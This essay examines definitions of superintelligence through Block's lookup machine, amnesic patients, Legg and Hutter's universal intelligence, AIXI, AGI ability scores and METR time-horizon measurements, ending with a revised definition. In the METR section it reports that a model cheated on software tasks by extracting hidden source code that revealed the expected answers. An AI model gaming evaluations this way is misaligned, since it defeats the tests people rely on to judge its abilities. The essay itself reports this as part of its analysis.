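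In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

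Nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, with a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean roughly having thought or reason, which is different from one person being cleverer than another. But his machine is also a problem for definitions of superintelligence. If the programmers were the world's best experts and spent ten years on every reply, the machine would beat any human at an hour of typed mathematics, diagnosis or legal advice, even though it only looks things up.

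Adding the learning condition wouldn't exclude the machine. If a user explained a card game invented that morning, the machine would play it well because its programmers had prepared for that explanation along with all the others. It would seem to have learned the game, and an examiner would have to look inside it to find out that it hadn't.

A defender of performance definitions can accept that the machine would be superintelligent, since a government would have as much to fear from it as from any other machine with the same abilities. They could also treat the definition as an explication in Carnap's sense, which only has to fit most cases and be fruitful. Block says this kind of reply would carry some weight if anyone had given a reason to expect his opponents' definition to be fruitful. There is probably more reason to expect this of definitions of superintelligence, since Good derived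 the idea of an intelligence explosion from one.

Block's example also isn't a good reason to dismiss frozen language models. Even trillions of parameters are far too few to store a reply to every possible conversation, so a model must compute most of its answers. Ng would also be more lenient than Block, and allows that a system that relies heavily on memorisation can be intelligent if its output is good.

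### The patient H.M.

The real case of Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., also bears on whether intelligence requires learning. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both of Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* He couldn't recognise the hospital staff, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. Yet *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71–72, both above average.

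Molaison was in some ways like a frozen model. He could use what he had learned before the operation and work with whatever was in front of him. Other patients show the same pattern. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Their average IQ was 105, and their only cognitive problems were with memory. One of them had taken part in the laboratory's earlier research and remembered none of the tasks.

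These patients are surely intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require the ability to keep learning new facts. Molaison could still acquire new motor skills, though, and he learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. According to the paper that gives his IQ, he also had problems with language.

IQ tests can also miss serious damage, because they consist of short tasks. *Hebb and Cattell* describes another epilepsy patient, K.M., whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgery on both frontal lobes. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, who reported the case, suggested studying how patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic change and organise their affairs, rather than concluding that people can do without their frontal lobes. A frozen model's high score on short questions calls for the same caution.

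Molaison had also had 27 years to learn before his operation. His case shows that having learned is different from still being able to learn. A frozen model likewise did its learning in training. A copy of such a model might never have learned anything itself, as Bostrom noted in 1998, but it would have the same abilities.

### The frozen expert in a changing world

A frozen system may outperform everyone today, but the world keeps changing. Suppose 5% of what it needs to know in a field goes out of date each year. After n years, the share that is still current is

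0.95ⁿ

or about 77% after five years and 60% after ten. A model frozen in 2026 could be giving advice in 2036 based on tax laws that no longer exist, while human accountants had kept up. Arithmetic would hold up better than tax law, but a system that fell behind in enough fields would stop being superintelligent.

Block discusses a similar objection to his machine, that it couldn't talk about the latest news. He answers that a system can be intelligent without knowing about current events, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. This answer works for intelligence in Block's sense, since a castaway can still think, but not for superintelligence, because nobody can outperform tax lawyers without knowing the current law.

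Block adds that the programmers could update the machine periodically. AI companies do something similar when they replace a model with a newly trained one, and a frozen model can also read a new law in its context window. So the decline might be slow, particularly if the system started with a large lead. The decline also wouldn't change whether the system was superintelligent at the start.

The frozen expert has a bigger problem with work that requires learning along the way. Each stage of a long research project builds on results that didn't exist when the project began. A therapist gets to know a patient over months. Molaison could have answered a question about a project, but presumably couldn't have run one that depended on remembering last week's meeting. Virtually all intellectual domains include such work, so a superintelligent system needs a way to keep what it learns, whether in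 its parameters or in good notes.

A superintelligence doesn't need to learn better than people, though. A machine might take twice as long as a good lawyer to learn a new statute, but then find arguments that no lawyer would have thought of and never overlook a precedent. It would win nearly every case, except perhaps one heard before it had learned the statute.

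## Measures of intelligence that count both knowledge and learning

A machine might learn statutes slowly but argue cases brilliantly. Whether it is smarter than a good lawyer depends on how much each ability counts. Several researchers have tried to settle such questions with a single score.

In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon counted both learning and knowledge when he defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". This is close to the proposed definition, but without the comparison to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, asked whether counting knowledge would make a library intelligent, and decided that knowledge counts only if a system can use it. They also thought the time a learner gets matters, because solving a hard problem immediately mostly shows experience, while solving it after unlimited time may only show that the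 system tried every possible answer.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition mentions neither knowledge nor learning, though an agent may need both to succeed.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's mathematical version, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a few tosses and changes its guess.

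The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, and:

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Environments may involve chance, as the coin game does.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
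- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 when k is 1 to 4, and 58 when k is 5. An agent that expected 58 would do badly in most simple environments, so it would get a low score.

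The limit on total reward addresses how long a learner may take. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round, while another earns only 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 from then on. The first has the higher total until round 640, and the second does after that. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how its limited reward is spread over time, rather than choosing a cut-off for every task. A slow learner therefore loses more in environments where most of the reward comes early.

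### Three games and two agents

A toy version with three environments shows how knowledge and learning affect the score. Each environment is a game in which the agent presses a left or right button ten times and earns 0.1 for each correct press. A coloured light shows which game the agent is playing.

- Red: left is always correct. Suppose this takes 3 bits to describe.
- Blue: left and right alternate. This takes 4 bits.
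- Green: the correct buttons follow an irregular pattern of ten presses. This takes 5 bits.

The first agent, the knower, has the answers to the red and green games stored in advance but can't learn, so it guesses in the blue game. The second agent, the learner, starts with no answers. On average it loses one round before it learns the red game and two before it learns the blue game. It can't work out the green pattern in ten rounds, so it guesses.

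| Game | Weight | Knower's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Blue | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Green | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.188 | 0.178 |

The knower scores slightly higher than the learner. A correct press earns 0.1 whether the agent remembered the answer or worked it out. An agent with the knower's memory and the learner's ability would score higher than either, with a total of 0.206.

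When the measure includes more environments, a narrow expert scores lower than a more general learner. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which would score very high at chess and very low at almost everything else. A simple program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would have a higher Υ, because it would earn a little extra reward in a huge number of environments.

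Knowledge can still replace learning to a surprising extent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent can get arbitrarily close to any achievable score by storing the right actions for enough of the early rounds, whatever it does afterward. This works because rewards in the distant future count for very little in their version of the measure. The agent resembles Block's lookup machine, which Legg and Hutter are willing to call intelligent because they care about how well a machine performs, not how it works inside.

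They also leave out how much computation an agent uses. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But an agent that needs less data does score higher on Υ, since the learner in the toy case loses points for every round it spends finding the rule.

### AIXI

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible Υ. It starts by assigning a probability to being in each environment that a program can describe, with higher probabilities for simpler environments. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all these environments. AIXI explores when the information is likely to be worth more than the reward it gives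 up, and stops once its uncertainty is low enough.

An agent that does best on average can still do badly in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After twelve rounds, the intelligent answer is clearly yes. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. AIXI would presumably say yes and be shot, while a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

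AIXI starts with no facts about the world, only a preference for simple explanations and a perfect way of learning from evidence. This seems to favour the learning condition, since AIXI gets the highest possible score. A trained language model would easily beat an untrained AIXI in a geography quiz, but AIXI's average score over all computable environments would be at least as high as the model's, because knowing facts such as the capital of Peru helps in so few of them.

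That is why Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with a training method rather than a trained model. A fair test would compare both learners' average scores over their whole lifetimes, including the early period before they have learned anything. Even if AIXI were given the model's training data first, a more specialised method might outperform it on a particular benchmark, but AIXI would eventually do better as the range of tasks grew.

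The range of tasks also affects how well people score. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. If so, a machine could beat people on Υ without being superintelligent in the standard sense, because it could still be unable to practise law. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the measure to tasks that people care about now or will in future. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, but the measure could instead give such tasks more weight. Either change would make knowledge of our own world much more valuable.

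### The score can't be computed

Like Chollet's measure, Υ depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. No computer, however fast, can run AIXI either.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no regularity that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern but passed them all, and it would count as random. They think it is better to keep the strong definition and look for better tests.

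One suggested test of intelligence generates random programs as environments, runs the agent in a large sample of them and combines the results. To make complexity computable, a tester could count a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Such a test can rank simple learning programs, but random programs contain no contract law or medicine, so a regulator would learn little from it about what a system could do in the world.

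### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to define K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for very complex objects, but simple environments dominate the score, and a few bits can matter a lot for them.

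Suppose the toy case used a different language with a built-in command for alternating, so that the blue game takes 3 bits and the red game 4. The knower's total falls to 0.156 and the learner's to 0.172, which puts the learner ahead even though neither agent has changed. So whether Υ favours knowledge or learning can depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

Legg and Hutter knew of this problem but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter showed that an unrestricted choice can make a large difference. They constructed a machine that assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a set routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI built with this machine follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because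 the risk of losing all future reward is too great. If the routine is bad, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary version of Υ. By manipulating the reference machine used in the measure instead of the agent's, they could also make an agent that does nothing score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and a defender of Υ can reasonably say that no one would choose them. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could define it as a machine with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone would have to choose the standard.

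A machine that is ahead in every domain on a limited list, such as the fields in which people work, is ahead however the domains are weighted. The list has to be limited because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be ahead of a rival across all computable environments. If the rival does better than the agent in one environment, there is always another that rewards the agent's choice forever and gives the rival nothing.

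*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula's weights. The criticism seems fair, because the tasks people care about most aren't necessarily simple. But dropping Occam's razor would leave the problem of choosing other weights.

### Ten human abilities

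In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) start from human psychology rather than the set of all computable tasks. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew partly out of Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence and underlies most modern IQ tests. They leave out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and weight the remaining ten equally.

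| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge and long-term memory storage correspond fairly well to the two halves of the proposed definition. Storage means acquiring new information from recent experience and keeping it. A typical test is to ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or a balance sheet in the format discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on storage and far higher on general knowledge.

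The on-the-spot reasoning category also tests learning, since it includes finding the rule behind a set of examples. GPT-5 scored 7 in this category but 0 for adaptation, which the researchers test with a card game. The player sorts cards without knowing the rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The adaptation score is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games from similarly indirect feedback.

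GPT-4 had 8 points for knowledge and none for reasoning, a gap that would be very unusual in a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues' score can't be used to identify a superintelligence, because 100% means only that a system matches a well-educated adult. The researchers deliberately exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people. If GPT-5 had known everything humanity knows, its general knowledge score would have risen by one point. Remembering new experiences as well as an educated adult does would have added ten points. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, so recalling what they already knew more reliably would also have raised their scores more than learning new facts.

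*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the psychological theory doesn't determine how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each ability should count or how to combine the results. Adding up the scores allows strong abilities to compensate for weak ones, whereas taking their geometric mean (multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root) would give both models zero because they scored zero for storage. These choices don't matter for a total of 100%, which requires full marks for everything, but they do matter for claims that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI or twice as close as GPT-4.

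The paper also mentions that how to treat memory is an open choice. An examiner could test a model alone or with software that saves notes, and the software might raise a storage score from zero to a respectable level. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities rather than tasks that a system can solve by compensating for a missing ability, which makes sense for diagnosing what a model lacks.

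A machine might also do well on tests designed for people without having the abilities those tests reveal in people. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a program could consist of separate tricks for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies, and be useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by specifying kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so examiners can keep writing new questions.

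No newer model seems to have a published profile on the same scale. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores. It grouped eight of the abilities into two broader dimensions and left out vision and hearing.

### SuperARC

Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, and his team's SuperARC test, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, focuses on that kind of ability. Like Υ, it relies on the idea of a short program. Given the sequence 010101010101, a chatbot could answer with the program "print 010101010101", which only copies the data. The program "print 01 six times" captures the pattern, and increasing the number predicts what comes next.

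Legg and Hutter describe an older test of this kind, the C-Test, which sorts puzzles by a computable version of complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g, has a complexity of 12 because it alternates between two simple series, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter.

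Some newer chatbots did worse than older ones, and a method from Zenil's own team that combines neural and symbolic techniques beat the chatbots on short binary sequences. This is evidence that language models can be poor at finding compact rules. But the team designed both the test and the winning method, and people use intelligence for much more than short strings of digits. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős Problem 1196 shows that a language model can also find a very good abstraction.

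SuperARC measures neither half of the proposed definition fully. Its puzzles need little knowledge of the world, and they don't test whether a system still remembers a rule a week later. Legg and Hutter's objection to the C-Test also applies, because the system only observes a sequence and never has to act, so it can't experiment to find out more. The choice of programming language is a particular problem with short sequences, where a few extra bits can be a large share of the program.

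If "flawless" abstraction means always finding the shortest program, no computer can be a superintelligence in Zenil's sense, for the same reason that no computer can calculate Υ. A system could meet a lower standard, such as finding shorter programs than any human can, but that still would not show that it could run a hospital.

### How task length affects the value of learning

Universal intelligence gives no separate credit for knowledge or learning, so their value depends on the tasks, especially on how long they last. Suppose the three button games last one round, ten rounds or a thousand, while the weights stay the same and perfect play still earns a total reward of 1. In the longest version, the green pattern repeats every ten rounds, and the learner works it out after losing about ten rounds.

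| Rounds | Knower | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

The learner has to guess if there is only one round, because it has had no chance to learn. Its early mistakes hardly matter over a thousand rounds, and it gets almost the highest possible total of 0.219.

A doctor in an emergency has to rely mostly on what they already know, while a researcher on a ten-year project has time to learn an unfamiliar field. A definition based on performance in both kinds of task therefore tests knowledge and learning without fixing how much of either a system must have. A system can make up for slow learning with better knowledge, or the other way round, as long as it succeeds at the tasks.

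Separate scores are more useful than a total for finding out why a system fails. GPT-5's 9 for knowledge and 0 for storage show a developer what to fix, which its total of 57 doesn't. They also show that a model can come close to a well-educated adult's general knowledge while retaining nothing new, so a high score for one is no evidence of a high score for the other.

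## The two conditions together, applied to test cases and current systems

GPT-5 had broad knowledge and retained nothing new, but a future system could be excellent at both. The proposed definition describes such a system, and the argument that it would be superintelligent goes roughly like this:

1. It starts with all public human knowledge, so it doesn't need ten years of study to reach the edge of a field.
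2. It learns more than a specialist would from each new experiment, court ruling or failed design.
3. It can therefore go beyond what people have recorded, in any field.
4. Its lead keeps growing until it greatly outperforms everyone.

Requiring both conditions avoids the main objections to each alone. A system that only had knowledge might never solve an open problem, but one that also learns well can discover things nobody knows yet. A learner without knowledge couldn't help a patient whose heart had just stopped, but a system that meets both conditions would already know what the cardiology textbooks say. Knowledge and learning also improve each other. Ryle's stupid chess player would apply his maxims better if he learned well from his games, and people who already speak Swedish learn Norwegian quickly.

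The last step doesn't follow, though, because the definition doesn't specify how much better than people the system must learn. After ten years, a system that learns 1% faster than the best specialist would be five weeks ahead of that specialist, which is not a great lead.

### Planning, judgement and other skills

A superhuman learner could also lack skills that take a long time to practise. Someone who manages five-year building projects completes about eight in a career. A machine that learned twice as much from each project would still need four projects, or 20 years, to match that person's skill, unless it could run several at once or learn from records and simulations. Judgement about which experiments to run can be just as slow to acquire, because a scientist may wait a year for a result and even then find it hard to tell a good choice from a lucky one.

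Social skill depends partly on other people. A mediator needs both sides to trust her, and some people would never confide in a machine, however well it understood them.

Even a machine that was certain to learn all of these skills might meet the definition years before it had them.

It is less clear that a superintelligence must act on goals of its own. Bostrom's 2014 book discusses "oracles", systems that only answer questions, as one possible form of superintelligence. This seems right, since an adviser whose plans always beat the best general's would outperform the general even if somebody else gave the orders. But the system would need to be able to pursue a goal it was given through many steps, because a lot of intellectual work consists of that.

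Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on independence. NDTV reported that he told its World Summit that what matters most is whether AI can combine the skills it needs to operate strategically and on its own. The skills he named were persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. He expects strategic thinking to improve if people give AI systems tasks such as running a company.

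### Six test cases

The table applies three definitions to six cases. The Bostrom column uses his 2014 wording, and the last column uses the benchmark from Genewein and colleagues, in which a machine has one year to do better than 30,000 experts do in ten. The frozen expert can finish long projects with notes, but it picks up new skills more slowly than people do.

| Case | Proposed definition | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
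|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect search engine | No: it doesn't learn | No: it excels only at finding things | No: it can't carry out a project |
| A frozen expert, far better than any individual in every field | No: it learns worse than people | Yes: only its performance counts | Unclear: 30,000 experts can do more than the best one |
| A fast learner with no knowledge | No: it fails the knowledge condition | Not yet: it can't do the work | Possibly, on problems that leave it time to study |
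| An emulated human mind, a thousand times faster | No: it knows only what one person knew | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Probably not: it has 1,000 years of work against 300,000 |
| A million cooperating human-level copies | Not at first: they know what one person knows | Possibly, as a collective superintelligence | Possibly: they do enough work, but perhaps not good enough |
| The strongest models of late 2026 | No: they fall short on both conditions | No: their abilities are too uneven | No: they often need help with a day's work |

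In a year the emulated mind could do a thousand years of thinking, a 300th of the experts' total. But the experts work in parallel for only ten years, so the emulated mind might beat them at a long proof where each step depends on the one before. It would probably lose at designing an airliner, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once.

In one year, the million copies put in a million person-years of work, over three times the experts' total, but their ideas have only that year to build on each other. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system's memory can be copied along with its code, so someone could brief one copy for a week and then duplicate it. However, they use "human-level" to mean roughly the median person, and a million such people might never solve a problem that needs one exceptional physicist. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence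 to vastly outperform any existing group. The world already has several million researchers, so the copies would have to work together much better than scientists do.

### Smith's case that superintelligence is already here

The economist Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in March 2026 that AI is already superintelligent. Computers have long had superhuman memory and speed, he wrote, and language models added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and conceptual analysis. With this combination, AI can do things no person can, such as read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its main conclusions.

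Smith grants that AI's abilities are jagged, but says humans' are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and his rabbit hears differences between sounds that he can't. Yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. He also suspects people may already be close to the theoretical limit at some things. Terence Tao is extraordinary at mathematics but presumably no better than other clever people at choosing a restaurant, and perhaps no machine could be much better at it either.

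Smith is right that a few weaknesses shouldn't disqualify a machine. If he is also right about restaurants, a definition needs something like Arbital's exception for tasks at which nobody can do much better. But a chimpanzee's advantage in working memory hardly matters in human affairs, while current models are weak at work that many people spend their days doing. Smith lists permanent autonomy and long-term memory among the things AI would still need to take control of the planet, but a machine would also need both to manage an ordinary office. His argument shows that AI is superintelligent only if the term covers any system with roughly human-level general abilities and a few that are far beyond ours, and Bostrom's definition requires much more than that.

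Turner's claim is narrower. He called AI abilities "spiky" and said that "in terms of mathematics, they are already in many ways superintelligent". He names the domain, as Bostrom advises when a system excels in only one. He said they still fall short in common sense, and estimated that superintelligence in general was a year to 18 months away.

The mathematical evidence is strong. Besides the October manuscripts, there is a report in TheZvi's newsletter *AI #196* (26 November 2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, Turner's claim is hard to deny for finding proofs, although a human mathematician shares the credit. Choosing which problems are worth solving is a different task. The same newsletter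 calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, even though they have read more prose than any person.

Training probably explains much of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a Lean proof or a program that has to pass tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. People also learn better from clear feedback, but they can learn a good deal from unclear feedback, such as a doubtful look or a project that went wrong for no obvious reason. So the models' weakness in judgement may partly come from a weakness in learning from this kind of feedback.

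### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models cope with longer tasks. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. It means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person that long, perhaps in a few minutes.

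Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The writer Ramez Naam gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With h = 16 hours, the formula fits both figures if k is 1, which gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how much the required reliability matters, since a manager who failed at one job in five would not seem superhuman.

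METR's method also no longer gives precise results for recent models. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test a horizon of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

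A more basic problem is that the tasks must be ones a computer can score. Witkin points out that they don't involve working with others and rarely penalize mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces, goals can change along the way and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well. METR's horizons therefore mostly cover the kind of work that suits models best.

METR addressed part of this problem on 20 November with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did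 worse than people. But models are improving. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

### Research work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now publish some figures on real work. In September OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. At that point, people had still intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own:

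| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still fail, or need help, on about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Their success rates have at least doubled in seven months, but part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

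Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

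Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Vague instructions and faulty tools don't explain the gap, because he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for them. Part of the gap exists because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the task can be up to ten times faster. A definition of superintelligence that compares AI with the best people should use the specialist's time.

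None of these figures measures how often a human researcher would have failed at the same tasks. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. So the models may already be more useful than a competent human assistant, but they contribute much less to deciding what to try. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Other researchers complained that agents lack "research taste".

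The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess for the overall speed-up is a factor of two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, "at least on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

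Even if the estimate is right, it describes people and AI working together, with people in control, rather than a machine that outperforms groups of experts on its own. Anthropic has three internal models that are better than any it has released, so tests of public models may be several months behind its best models.

GDPx, a benchmark by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), covers eleven valuable fields, including law, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12%, which doesn't suggest that it has mastered virtually every domain, though how far it is below human level depends on what specialists would score.

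The strongest models of late 2026 therefore aren't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. They also fail the proposed definition, since the leading model in August missed a third of the questions on a factual recall test, and models keep little of what they learn on the job unless software saves it. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in small games doesn't change that. The gap in learning matters more than the gap in knowledge, because a model that knew every missing date and name would still lose track of a school renovation. Learning on the job as well as a good employee might fix that.

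### The smallest repair

The proposed definition is too broad because it includes systems that barely meet both conditions. The machine that learns 1% faster than the best specialists would qualify on its first day, before it was noticeably better than people at anything else. The definition is also too narrow because it excludes systems that perform brilliantly without meeting both conditions, such as the frozen expert. Taken literally, it excludes any machine that lacks even a minor piece of human knowledge, such as the contents of Shropshire's parish records.

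Adding a third condition, P, for greatly outperforming people in virtually all domains, would solve only half of the problem:

S ⇔ (K ∧ L ∧ P)

This excludes the marginal learner, but it still excludes the frozen expert. Removing K or L from the original definition wouldn't help enough either, because neither condition requires a large lead in performance.

A small change of wording solves both problems. Instead of requiring AI to know everything and learn better than people, the definition can require it to know enough and learn well enough for a purpose:

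*Superintelligence is AI that knows enough and learns well enough to greatly outperform the best people in virtually all intellectual domains.*

This is now a performance definition, close to Bostrom's. Knowledge and learning produce the performance, but they no longer have separate thresholds. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, as long as the system does the work in time.

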